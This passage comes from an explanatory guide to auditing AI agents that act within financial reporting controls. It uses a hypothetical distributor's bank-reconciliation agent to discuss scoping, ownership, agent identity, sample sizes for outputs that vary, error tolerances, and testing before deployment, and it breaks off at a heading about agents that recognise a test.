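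The agent can act as a **monitor** of other controls. Suppose the distributor's branches reconcile their own bank accounts by hand, and the agent flags any reconciliations that are late or contain unexplained differences. An error by the agent could leave a failed control unnoticed, though it would not put a wrong entry in the ledger. The auditor asks how many failures the agent misses and whether anyone follows up its alerts. Emett points out that monitoring systems need monitoring too, and that one of their risks is alert fatigue, in which staff miss real incidents because there are too many alerts. The auditor can also test some of the branch reconciliations directly.

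### Capability types and scoping

Emett sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types by what the AI does rather than by product, because products change quickly. The reconciliation agent covers seven of the types.

| Capability type | What the AI does | In the reconciliation agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures raw data | Reads the bank feed and customers' notes |
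| Data transformation and integration | Cleans and combines data | Puts bank and ledger references into a common form |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Handles high-volume tasks | Matches lines and posts the matches |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Carries out multi-step tasks with little human input | Chooses its searches and sends items to the queue |
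| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts, insights or draft analyses | Infers that the missing $20 is a bank fee |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Scans activity for anomalies | Not used, unless it also checks the branches |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condenses large amounts of information | Gathers the documents that support a queued match |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helps people through an interface | Presents its proposed match to an accountant |

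The types help auditors see where an error could start. A wrong match could come from a misread note, a garbled reference or a bad inference about a fee, and each needs a different check. KPMG warns that a company may miss risks if it considers only one capability, and that a control combining several capabilities needs clearly defined ownership. Uniqus Consultech advises starting with the accounts and the likely misstatements, then finding the agents that affect them. By that standard, "AI in payables" is too broad a description to test.

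An agent's capability type does not determine its role. The same matching ability can serve as a process step, a control or a helper, depending on the role management claims for it. The FEI framework addresses this question more directly by distinguishing AI embedded in a process from AI relied upon as a control. A reconciliation agent is embedded when another control catches its errors, and relied upon when its own matches are the evidence. A helper counts as embedded only as long as a person actually reviews its work.

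Embedded agents still matter to the auditor. Uniqus Consultech brings an agent within ICFR if it does any of the following:

- performs or supports a control;
- produces information that a control relies on;
- initiates, authorises or records a transaction;
- changes relevant reference data, such as a supplier's bank details;
- can affect a significant account or disclosure.

The last item is so broad that it could include a sales agent that offers discounts, since discounts affect revenue. Such an agent is in scope but is not a control, and the auditor would look for the controls around it.

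Companies seem reluctant to let agents act as controls. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on the firm's work with clients, reports that most finance leaders consider AI manageable when it supports human decisions, but see AI that executes controls independently as a challenge for current audit frameworks. Concerns about governance and auditability also keep AI largely out of journal entry processing, so the distributor goes further than most companies by posting entries automatically.

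### AI that nobody listed

Management cannot classify an agent it does not know about. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) describes two kinds of such AI. "Invisible AI" is built into everyday tools, including the ERP systems that many companies use to keep their accounts. "Shadow AI" is AI that employees use outside approved channels.

Suppose the distributor's software supplier sends an update with a feature that guesses which customer made each payment. Management has not named the feature as a control, so it is a process step. But the reconciliation agent now reads a ledger that contains its guesses, and an auditor who tests the agent on data from before the update will not see their effect.

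Emett recommends an inventory of AI uses, backed by periodic scans or surveys. Each entry records an owner, an objective, the capability type, the data sources, the model and how critical the use is. To find AI uses, KPMG's 2024 guide suggests asking human resources whether any department wants to hire a prompt engineer, and asking the people who allocate software costs about spending on AI.

According to KPMG, most finance departments can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to account for everything in use. Some external auditors now include whether all AI has been identified in their quarterly attestation requirements. A manager's statement that the company uses no other AI is weak evidence if the manager has no way to check.

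### A reviewer who approves everything

An AI agent that assists an accountant may become a control, with no change to the software, if the accountant approves every item in the queue. Uniqus Consultech argues that a person who only glances at a proposal before approving it has left the decision to the agent. The auditor cannot tell from signatures alone whether this has happened, because a sign-off by itself gives little or no evidence that a review works, according to the PCAOB alert.

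The agent's proposals may be right, so a high approval rate does not prove that the accountants are careless. The confidence scores provide a rough check. If the 800 queued proposals have an average score of 0.85 and the scores are accurate, about 120 of the proposals are wrong. If the accountants reject none that month, either they missed about 120 errors or the scores are too low. The auditor can find out which by re-performing some of the approved matches from the bank statement and the customers' accounts.

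The accountant might also ask a chatbot whether a match looks right, but that adds a second AI output without re-performing the match. KPMG suggests that companies consider a policy on when humans must be involved, such as one that bans managers from using AI to review AI output.

### Segregation of duties across several agents

Companies usually enforce segregation of duties through access rights, but this can fail when several agents hand work to one another, even if each agent has suitable permissions.

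*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents on four software platforms. One agent closed sales, another posted the revenue, a third bought the outside services needed to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updated sales commissions. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the company's margin after paying for the outside services. No person had reviewed the economics of a transaction from start to finish.

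Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the audit and consulting firm PwC, do not name the company, and the story may be an illustration. It is also an imperfect example of broken segregation of duties, because paying too much commission loses money but is not an accounting error if the books record the payment correctly. The revenue entries, which the agent posted before the related costs were fully visible, are a greater risk to the accounts.

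The problem is clearer if the distributor adds two agents. The reconciliation agent finds that a customer has underpaid by $180 and notes "probably damaged goods". A credit agent reads the note and drafts a credit for $180. An approval agent confirms that the credit has a documented reason and approves it. No agent can both draft and approve a credit, so an access review finds nothing wrong. But the documented reason is only the reconciliation agent's guess, and the three agents have together cancelled part of a debt without independent evidence.

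Separating duties between two people works partly because the second person can notice something the first missed. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so separating their permissions offers less protection. Uniqus Consultech lists correlated error among the risks of agents that coordinate other agents. It recommends separating identities, tools, data and configuration, and requiring payments to pass independent authorisation and fixed checks that the proposing agent can neither satisfy nor alter.

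Acciarri and Sullivan recommend assessing the combined actions of all the agents in a transaction and applying access and change controls to the orchestration layer, the software that routes work between agents. An auditor of the distributor could pick a few credits and look for a step in each where a person or a fixed check brought in evidence that did not come from another agent. The auditor would find no such step for the $180 credit.

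### An agent that uses a person's login

Access controls depend on an auditor being able to tell who did what. If the reconciliation agent works under the login of one of the two accountants, the ledger records its 9,200 automatic postings under that accountant's name, along with the queued items the accountant approved. The auditor cannot separate the agent's work from the review of it. The agent also inherits every permission the accountant has. If the accountant later gets the right to approve supplier payments, so does the agent, although nobody decided that it should.

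Uniqus Consultech would prohibit agents from using shared human credentials. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and logs would connect every action to a workflow, a software version and an approver. BDO advises auditors to check whether a company's regular reviews of user access cover agents. Whether they do may depend on how an agent reaches the accounting system. An agent may be part of the system, work from outside through the screens that employees use, or connect directly through an application programming interface (API), a channel for software to exchange data and commands. Agents that use the employees' screens seem most likely to use an employee's login.

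Agent identity has no settled technical standard yet. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public basic questions about it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, including how companies might identify agents and how agents differ from other software.

One of NIST's aims is to trace each action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Without waiting for the result, the distributor could give the agent its own account, with no right to change settings or approve queued items. An auditor would then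 be able to tell the agent's postings from an accountant's.

### The argument for auditing agents like other controls

The SEC's chief accountant, COSO and FEI all hold that existing control principles still apply to AI. For an auditor to get reasonable assurance about an agent as about any other control, seven premises have to hold:

1. The agent has a stated objective and an owner.
2. Tests predict its behaviour over the period.
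3. It withstands unusual and hostile inputs.
4. The company and its auditor can reconstruct its actions.
5. The company knows about and approves changes to it.
6. People catch enough of the remaining errors.
7. Whoever checks the agent is independent.

Auditors can often take much for granted with older controls. Uniqus Consultech identifies four assumptions behind traditional control designs: a person is responsible for each judgment, systems behave deterministically, access roles separate duties, and changes go through managed releases. Agents can violate all four, so a company has to demonstrate for each agent what it used to assume.

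The agent's role determines how much each premise matters. If the agent is a helper, the conclusion depends mostly on people catching its errors. If it posts 9,200 matches that nobody reviews, the conclusion depends heavily on whether tests predict its behaviour. An accountant who reviews only the queue cannot make up for weak tests of the automatic postings.

### Whether agents have an objective and an owner

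Companies can satisfy the first premise with ordinary management work. Emett asks them to define objectives, boundaries and success criteria for every use of generative AI, and to specify which uses are unacceptable. A company can still write these down when outputs vary, but it then also has to state how much error is acceptable.

The distributor has not yet done this. It has set a task, a threshold and an owner, but no limit on wrong postings. An auditor who finds 92 wrong entries in a month therefore cannot tell whether the agent met its objective. The controller could write that no more than 0.2% of automatic postings may be wrong and that the wrong postings must total less than $20,000 a month. On 9,200 postings, the 0.2% limit would allow 18 errors. The auditor should also compare the written objective with the agent's prompt. The design is faulty if the objective requires accuracy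 but the agent is prompted to clear as many lines as possible.

The controller remains the control's real owner even though a second person must approve changes to the threshold. That approval keeps one person from loosening the control alone. Ownership is weaker where agents form a chain. In Acciarri and Sullivan's example, each platform's security team approved its own agent's permissions, but nobody was responsible for the whole transaction. A company with such a chain needs an owner for the workflow as well as for each agent.

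Surveys suggest that many companies have not reached this point. Deloitte reports that only 25% of organisations say they have a fully implemented AI governance programme, and 21% a mature governance model for autonomous agents. In a 2026 RSM survey, only two-thirds of respondents said they apply governance controls before AI reaches pilots or production. Both firms sell advice on governance, and none of these figures measures how many agents lack an owner. But together with KPMG's finding about AI that companies cannot account for, they make it unlikely that every agent affecting the accounts has an owner.

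The premise holds for an agent like the distributor's once the controller adds an error limit, but not for AI that nobody has listed. Meeting the premise gives the auditor a standard to test against and a person to question, but it doesn't show that the agent works. If management relies on an agent that lacks an owner or a measurable objective, the auditor may have a design deficiency to report before testing any matches.

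## How many tests are enough when outputs vary

The distributor's auditor can test against the controller's 0.2% limit on wrong postings, but still has to decide how many of the agent's 9,200 monthly postings to check and whether good results in one month are evidence about the next. With a fixed program, auditors often need only a few tests every few years.

### Why a few tests are enough for a fixed program

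Suppose the distributor still used a fixed rule that compares amount, reference and date. An auditor could test the rule with four deposits, one that meets all three conditions and three that each fail a different one. If the program handles these correctly, it will almost certainly do the same for thousands of others, because the same code processes every deposit. AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), part of an Australian auditing standard, lists consistent application of predefined business rules as a benefit of IT for internal control. The Journal of Accountancy explains that this consistency may allow auditors to test less.

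The PCAOB also lets auditors carry the result into later years, a practice called benchmarking. Its reasoning, in Appendix B of AS 2201, is that entirely automated controls do not generally break down through human failure. An auditor may conclude that such a control is still effective, without repeating the previous year's tests of its operation, on two conditions:

- The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
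- The auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the baseline, which is the last time the auditor tested it.

Benchmarking suits a control better if the auditor can trace the control to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and the company has a reliable report of when each program was compiled. The PCAOB warns that a control can fail even when its code hasn't changed. A program that calculates interest also depends on its table of rates, and a control designed for positive amounts stops working when credits appear. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline periodically. The PCAOB gives no fixed interval, but the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate, or sooner after a significant configuration change.

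Auditors cannot benchmark a control that a person performs. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered AS 2110, auditors who rely on manual controls have to test how consistently people apply them. They normally do this by sampling. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives typical sample sizes of two for a monthly control, eight for a weekly one and 30 for one that operates at least daily. It adds that controls often turn out to have failed outside the sample, even at large companies that appear well run.

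### The assumption an agent breaks

Four deposits are enough to test the fixed rule because each represents all the deposits the rule treats the same way, and the auditor can identify those from the code. An agent has no such rule for the auditor to read. It might correctly match the $6,130 deposit to two invoices less a fee, then mishandle a $7,480 deposit with the same structure because the customer worded the payment note differently.

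An agent's results can vary in several ways, and each calls for different evidence:

- **Between runs:** the agent gets the same deposit and the same documents twice and gives two different answers.
- **Between items:** the agent is right about some deposits and wrong about others, even if it would repeat each answer every time.
- **Over time:** the agent makes more mistakes in November than in March, because the vendor has updated the model or customers have changed how they pay.

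Acciarri and Sullivan argue that companies could test traditional controls periodically because those controls were stable and followed rules. For agents, they recommend broader sampling and continuous monitoring.

The PCAOB's conditions for benchmarking are also harder for an agent to meet. According to BDO, general controls may have to cover the model, the data pipelines that feed it and the orchestration software, and vendors may run some of these. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. The distributor's vendor can still change its model, even though the distributor cannot.

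Parts of the agent are still ordinary code, such as the fixed rule that applies the posting threshold and the $50,000 limit. An auditor could benchmark that rule while sampling the matches. The benchmark would show that the system applies the threshold correctly, but not that a score above 0.95 means the match is right.

### What fixed settings and pinned versions restore

A language model normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the word with the highest probability. A company can also pin the model version, so that the vendor's updates do not reach its agent until staff install them.

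Pinning removes one cause of change over time, and setting the temperature to zero removes much, but not all, of the variation between runs. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly altered the calculations. Khatchadourian and Franco also had to keep the order in which their system retrieved documents constant, because a different order could change the answer.

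Neither measure addresses variation between items. A perfectly repeatable agent can still handle one deposit correctly and a similar one incorrectly, and it will repeat that mistake every time it processes the second deposit. Pinning also doesn't prevent errors on new kinds of payment. Elggren, Qiu and Norton of the accounting firm Crowe write in *AI for ICFR* (2026) that external auditors will want evidence that management found and corrected performance problems throughout the period, as well as before launch.

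### How often repeated runs disagree

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs in each condition. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so only 12.5% of the time. The rates for two mid-sized models were 75% and 56% on questions about banks' annual reports. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but the evidence is thin because they tested only one very large model and IBM makes one of the two small models that scored 100%. They also counted any change of wording as a difference, which matters little if the agent still picks the same invoices.

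Consistency also depended on the task. Raising the temperature to 0.2 left database queries stable but reduced consistency on the annual-report questions to between 25% and 75%.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents decided whether simulated data showed that investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 15% of the samples that contained a weak real pattern, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 samples. Judging a faint statistical pattern is also harder than matching most lines on a bank statement.

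Studies of document work suggest that an agent's consistency depends on what it has to extract. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. It reports that the differences came from the questions, and that no single run stood out. Answers about what data the paper used were more alike than answers that called for an assessment. A reconciliation agent would probably read the amount in a payment note the same way each time, but be less consistent in explaining why $20 is missing.

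In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), most models' accuracy scores typically varied by less than three points over three runs. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, was much less stable, so a company cannot assume that its own model will be stable.

Total scores can be steadier than individual answers. *QuantEval* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, found that three models' scores on questions and reasoning varied by less than half a percentage point between runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. Similarly, the distributor's agent could make about 92 errors every time it processed a month's deposits, with a partly different set of errors each time. An auditor could then estimate how many matches would be wrong, even though nobody could predict which ones. An auditor can therefore still test an agent whose outputs vary, but needs a sample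 big enough to estimate its error rate.

### What a clean sample proves

If an agent gets a share *p* of its postings wrong, the chance that *n* independent tests show no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the tests show no errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because at any higher error rate the chance of that result would be below 5%.

| Tests, all without error | 95% upper bound on error rate | Wrong entries at that rate, out of 9,200 | Wrong entries at that rate, out of 20,000 |
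| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,039 | 2,259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 874 | 1,901 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 455 | 990 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 92 | 199 |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | 18 | 40 |

An auditor who checks 25 postings by an agent with a 1% error rate will find nothing wrong 78% of the time. To support the controller's 0.2% limit, the auditor needs 1,497 tests with no errors, or about 250 hours of work at ten minutes each. A single error in the sample raises the number of tests needed. To show that the error rate is below 1%, for example, the auditor would need 473 tests instead of 299.

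The number of tests needed depends on the error rate the auditor wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many items the agent posts. If the distributor grew until its agent posted 20,000 items a month, a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong entries a month instead of 92, but 299 clean tests would still be enough to support the conclusion that the error rate is below 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to people, and auditors have long accepted samples of 25 or 30 for manual controls. But a missed review does less damage than an agent's wrong match, which makes the entry itself wrong. If a supervisor skips one reconciliation in ten, most of the entries in it are probably right anyway. ISACA's *From Sample-Based Testing to Continuous Assurance* also argues that 25-item samples no longer suit systems that change daily.

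The PCAOB requires enough evidence for an opinion on ICFR as a whole, not on each control separately, so auditors do not have to get all their assurance from one control. They must also test the figures directly for every relevant assertion in the accounts. In August 2026 the IAASB, which sets international standards, proposed letting auditors respond to some lower risks by testing controls alone, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The proposal, open for comment until 15 December 2026, also clarifies that evidence from a previous period may be appropriate. If the IAASB adopts the change, an auditor who tests too few of an agent's postings may have no direct test of the figures to rely on instead.

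### Repeated runs and errors that share a cause

If an auditor reached 299 tests by running the $6,130 deposit 299 times, the results would show how reliably the agent handles that deposit but very little about the other 9,199.

The return-predictability study suggests that repeating tests on the same data adds little. For Opus, differences between runs on the same data accounted for 26% of the variance in a single decision, and differences between samples accounted for the other 74%. Suppose the distributor's agent had the same split and the auditor ran each of 20 deposits three times. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 60 results would be equivalent to about 24 independent tests. Even unlimited repeats of the same 20 deposits would be equivalent to only 27.

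Repeated runs can also give false reassurance. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), researchers ran models ten times on the same 100 items. In one set-up, Llama 3.3-70B gave the same answers in all ten runs, but only 31% of them were right. Across all the set-ups, taking the majority answer improved average accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Running an agent on the same deposit several times helps an auditor find matches that change between runs, but not mistakes the agent makes consistently. Repeats are more useful for testing hostile inputs, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

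Errors can also share a cause, such as a document format that the tool handles badly. The error rate in a sample then depends on how many of those documents it happens to include. Emett describes a tool that extracted contract clauses accurately from clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. Another tool misread a new supplier template and recorded "no discount".

Suppose one of the distributor's large customers starts paying in instalments in November. The agent treats each first instalment as full payment less a discount, and closes 300 invoices on which the customer still owes an average of $4,000. Tests of postings from January to September cannot reveal these errors. A random sample of 299 from the whole year's 110,400 postings would miss all 300 errors 44% of the time. The auditor could then correctly conclude that the error rate was below 1%, since these errors make up only 0.27%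 of postings. But every error understates the amount customers owe, by a total of $1.2 million.

An auditor who finds one of these errors should look for its cause before counting it as one failure in 299. Checking the customer's other payments would quickly reveal the rest of the errors. Auditors can also choose test cases to cover known differences between customers and document types, instead of leaving that coverage to chance.

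### Tolerances and the meaning of "control failure"

Emett suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change because generative AI is probabilistic. Companies would set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability and how fast the model changes. A control would fail when the system left those ranges, rather than passing or failing on a single measure.

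There is a good case for setting error tolerances in advance. The PCAOB already accepts that an effective control may sometimes deviate, and a zero-error standard would fail every agent that posts thousands of entries. Setting tolerances in advance also stops management from seeing the error rate before deciding what is acceptable. Using several measures can close gaps that one leaves open. For example, the controller's 0.2% limit alone would allow 18 wrong postings a month of up to $50,000 each, or up to $900,000 in total. The separate $20,000 limit on their combined value rules that out.

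But an agent can stay within its tolerances and still cause a material error. Suppose it makes $19,000 of wrong postings every month, within the $20,000 limit, and all of them understate what customers owe. If nobody corrects them, the errors add up to $228,000 by year-end. If an error of $200,000 is material for the distributor, its accounts are materially wrong.

In their tests, Khatchadourian and Franco treated two amounts that differed by no more than 5% as equivalent, citing materiality in accounting. That tolerance can be too loose for an individual item. On the $6,130 deposit, 5% is about $306, more than 15 times the missing bank fee. Auditors set materiality for the accounts as a whole, so a percentage that is reasonable for a company's profit can be far too loose when applied to thousands of separate entries.

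Under AS 2201, staying within a company's own tolerances does not excuse a weakness. The auditor judges the weakness by the misstatement it could let through and considers the total value of the transactions exposed to it. Another control can compensate for the agent's errors only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. Good scores for explainability or bias cannot compensate for wrong entries.

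The controller should start from the largest total error acceptable in the accounts, allow for errors that accumulate or share a cause, and subtract only what other controls have been shown to catch. If that gives a limit of $100,000 for the year, a monthly limit of $20,000 is too high, because five months of errors at that level would reach the yearly limit.

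## Testing before deployment, including stress testing

Before the agent posts anything to the ledger, the distributor needs evidence that the agent can stay within the controller's limits. The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes one way to collect that evidence. The FRC wrote it for audit firms' own tools, but a company can test an agent in much the same way.

### How audit firms certify their own tools

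To meet the UK's quality management standard, audit firms often require a tool to pass an internal approval, called certification, before audit teams may use it.

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case. Approval to summarise board minutes would not cover reviewing contracts, even with the same software. A firm that defines its use cases broadly needs fewer certifications, but each takes more work. If the distributor defined its use case as matching bank lines to the ledger, it would need new tests before using the agent on supplier statements.

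The certification team may first examine the tool's inputs. It can evaluate the prompts the designers wrote and the sources the tool will consult, but not the prompts auditors will write later. It usually can't evaluate the model's training data either, because vendors may not share it. The team may also evaluate how the tool's parts fit together and how each part works internally. The firm can use a component it can't inspect, but it may then have to test the outputs more.

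The FRC lists four kinds of test case. For the reconciliation agent, they might look like this:

- **Expected cases:** a customer pays one invoice in full.
- **Edge cases:** a deposit is for exactly $50,000, the limit for automatic posting.
- **Diverse cases:** the payments come from customers of every size and habit, because nobody can easily predict where an opaque tool will do badly.
- **Known problems:** a deposit fits two sets of invoices equally well, which tests for overconfidence.

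The firm also decides how many faults it will tolerate and how serious they may be. The FRC gives no number because the answer depends on how auditors will use the output and how closely people will review it. A firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure still leaves the whole audit with less risk than the alternatives. That is reasonable in principle, but the risk of each option is a matter of judgment, and a firm that has already paid for a tool has an incentive to favor it.

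Before full certification, a firm may release the tool to a few teams, which often run the full old procedure alongside the new one. The distributor could do the same by having the agent only propose matches while the accountants reconcile the same lines. The accountants should finish their own matches before they see the agent's, or they may just agree with it. Emett lists seasonality among the factors that can make generative AI less reliable, so the trial should include at least one quarter-end.

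Good results from such a trial support the agent's design effectiveness, but only live use can show its operating effectiveness.

### Where deficient output comes from

The FRC distinguishes deficient output from two other risks. The first is that auditors misuse a good output, for instance by treating a tool's summary of the leases in a contract as a summary of the whole contract. The second is that the firm's methodology permits a procedure that fails auditing standards even when the output is good. For example, a tool might look at every item in a population but provide weaker evidence about each item than a traditional test would, and the methodology must not overstate what that evidence proves.

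Deficient output can come from the language model or from the ordinary components around it, such as document loaders, calculators and connectors to other systems. People can also cause it by giving poor instructions. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool compares each of a company's controls with set criteria and then combines the results. Its instructions don't include looking for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the controls as a whole too highly. Out-of-date or badly catalogued information can also make the output deficient, even if the tool otherwise works.

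Errors can also arise when a firm combines components, even if each one does its job. The FRC divides this combination risk into three types, which the distributor's agent could run into as follows:

- **Amplification** makes a small error bigger as other components process it. The agent misreads one customer's reference and posts a wrong match, then finds that match in the ledger next month and uses it as a guide for ten more.
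- **Information distortion** changes the meaning of information as it passes through several steps. A customer writes "less bank charges, if any". One step shortens this to "less charges", and the next treats a $300 shortfall as a charge the customer was entitled to deduct.
- **Interface** errors occur when components do not communicate as intended. The bank's file uses a minus sign for money leaving the account, while the ledger uses it for credits to a customer.

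Testing each part separately would miss the distorted note, because the shortened version is a fair summary and the later step reads it correctly. So the distributor has to test the whole agent as well as its parts. It should also keep the intermediate outputs so testers can find the step where the meaning changed.

### The contract review example

The FRC describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to choose which contracts to test when it audits revenue. Auditors often test a sample of the contracts that seem riskiest, and the firm wants to choose that sample better. The tool works in six steps:

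1. One component splits each contract into labelled sections, so that the tool can cite the exact passage behind each finding.
2. The language model extracts wording that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue.
3. The tool records clear indicators, such as a refund term or a contract length above a set limit.
4. The model evaluates less clear wording, for example on whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. Each indicator has its own prompt, and the model refers doubtful cases to a person.
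5. A calculator weights the indicators and gives each contract a risk score.
6. The auditor tests every contract with a score above a threshold.

The output can be wrong because the prompt asks for the wrong content, the model misses or misjudges content, or the weights or threshold are badly chosen. The firm tests each prompt on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and few or many indicators. It includes ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person. It also checks the scores for real and invented combinations of indicators, then tests the whole tool on a representative range of contracts.

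Suppose a contingent payment adds three points to a contract's score, a refund term adds two, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above four. A contract with both scores five, so the auditor tests it. If the model misses the refund term, the contract scores three and nobody tests it. If the threshold were two, the auditor would test it, along with every other contract that scores three or four.

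The assurance from this procedure depends on how well the tool finds risky contracts and how thoroughly the auditor tests them. Suppose the client has 2,000 contracts, 40 of which contain revenue errors, and the tool selects 200 contracts that include 32 of the 40. The auditor could test all 200 perfectly and still miss the other eight. If the tool had found only 20 of the 40, the auditor would miss 20, and the results from the selected contracts would give little sign of it. The FRC names overestimating the tool's effectiveness as the main risk to the methodology. Auditors are told to watch for signs of trouble among the unselected contracts, and other revenue procedures may supply part of the assurance.

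The FRC considers the tool's accuracy in testing a good proxy for its accuracy in use because, by default, nobody reviews its classifications contract by contract. The same reasoning would apply to the distributor's automatic postings. But accuracy in testing is a good proxy only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real ones, so a tool that did well on retailers' contracts may do badly on a shipbuilder's.

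### Performance testing and stress testing

Performance testing means running the agent on cases with known right answers and measuring its errors. It estimates how often the agent will be wrong in ordinary use, so the mix of cases should roughly match ordinary use, and there must be enough cases to check the error rate against the controller's 0.2% limit. Stress testing means running the agent in rare, extreme or degraded conditions that arise without anyone intending to deceive. Adversarial testing covers inputs written to mislead the agent.

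Testers should report results for ordinary and difficult lines separately. Suppose the distributor's test contains 1,200 ordinary lines, all of which the agent gets right, and 300 difficult ones, of which it gets 30 wrong. The combined error rate is 2%, ten times the controller's limit. But if only 1% of real lines are difficult, the same results suggest that the agent would get about 0.1% of real lines wrong. The 2% figure makes the agent look too unreliable to use, while the 0.1% figure doesn't show that it gets 10% of difficult lines wrong, which matters a great deal in a month when they are common.

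### Known right answers and their errors

A performance test needs an answer key. The easiest source is a past month that staff have already reconciled, but the key will include their mistakes. If the key is wrong for 1% of 1,500 cases, a perfect agent will appear to make 15 errors and exceed the 0.2% limit, while an agent that makes the same 15 mistakes as the staff will appear perfect.

A better answer key comes from having two accountants match the lines separately and a third person settle disagreements. Both accountants may still misread the same vague note, so for large amounts the distributor could ask the customer which invoices the payment covered. Testers can also invent cases with known answers, which makes the key certain but the cases less realistic. Emett suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models, which is an easy way to find cases that deserve a second look,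 though the models can agree on a wrong answer.

Some deposits can't be matched to a single invoice with certainty. If a customer owes two invoices of $2,150 each and pays $2,150 without a note, the key should list the queue as the correct answer, and an agent that picks an invoice fails even if it happens to pick the right one.

Past data can also reveal the answers to the agent, because it searches the ledger, and today's ledger already contains the matches that staff made last March. Testers therefore have to restore the ledger to its state on the day each deposit arrived. They also have to keep some cases back from the developers. In another of the FRC's examples, a firm refines its prompts after early tests reveal faults. This is sensible, but good results on those same cases then prove little. If the answer key contains the accountants' mistakes, adjusting a prompt until the agent agrees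 with every answer makes the agent repeat them.

When the agent and the answer key disagree, someone should check the bank statement and the customer's account before counting an error. Testers should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong in the same way.

### A stress test for the reconciliation agent

The distributor could start with five conditions and agree on the pass criteria before anyone sees a result.

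| Condition | Test | The agent passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month-end volume | 4,000 bank lines arrive in one night, twice the previous record | Every line reaches the ledger or the queue exactly once by 6 a.m., with no more wrong postings than when the agent processes the same lines in ordinary batches |
| Missing data feed | One bank's daily file does not arrive | It reports the account as incomplete within an hour and does not mark it as reconciled; when the file arrives, it processes each line once |
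| Changed file format | A bank swaps the day and the month in its dates | It posts nothing from the file and alerts a person |
| Supplier's new billing cycle | 20 suppliers switch from monthly to quarterly invoices, while old disputed invoices for the same total are still open | It matches each payment to the quarterly invoice or sends it to the queue |
| Conflicting instructions | The agent's instructions tell it to clear the oldest invoice first and also to follow the customer's note; 20 notes name a newer invoice | It sends all 20 payments to the queue and states the conflict |

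High volume can cause wrong answers as well as delays. If a ledger search times out and returns nothing, the agent may conclude that the customer has no open invoices. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends running real agents from start to finish, because loops of synthetic prompts do not capture the complexity and variety of real work. It also replays recorded workloads to compare hardware and software releases without the agent's own variability. For the distributor, a replay would show whether the servers can handle the volume, and a full run would show whether the agent still finds the right invoices. The agent's results vary a little from run to run, so testers should process the ordinary batches several times before attributing extra errors to the volume.

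A missing file is dangerous because an account with no bank lines has no unmatched lines, so its reconciliation looks perfect. The agent's flexibility becomes a weakness when the day and month in a date are swapped. A fixed program might reject a file with 25 in the month's place, but a language model may work out what the bank meant and carry on. It would then have to guess whether 03/04 is 3 April or 4 March. Before the model reads anything, ordinary code can check that every expected file has arrived and that its dates fall within the right period, which can catch both problems. The auditor could then test that code as a fixed program.

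The last two conditions depend on the model's judgment, so they need more cases. Getting 20 correct results out of 20 is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the condition occurs and what else would catch the error. The distributor should also test conditions in combination, since a late bank file is most likely to cause trouble on the last night of the month.

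Testers should use a copy of the ledger. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens customer service agents in simulations before release. Batches of 100 simulated tasks took under ten minutes and exposed failures in how the agents called their tools. The tools that change records returned synthetic responses, so the simulation did not test changes to real records. Nubank also uses live evaluation. A similar test at the distributor could show that the agent requested the right posting, but not that the real ledger recorded it correctly.

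### Agents that recognise a test

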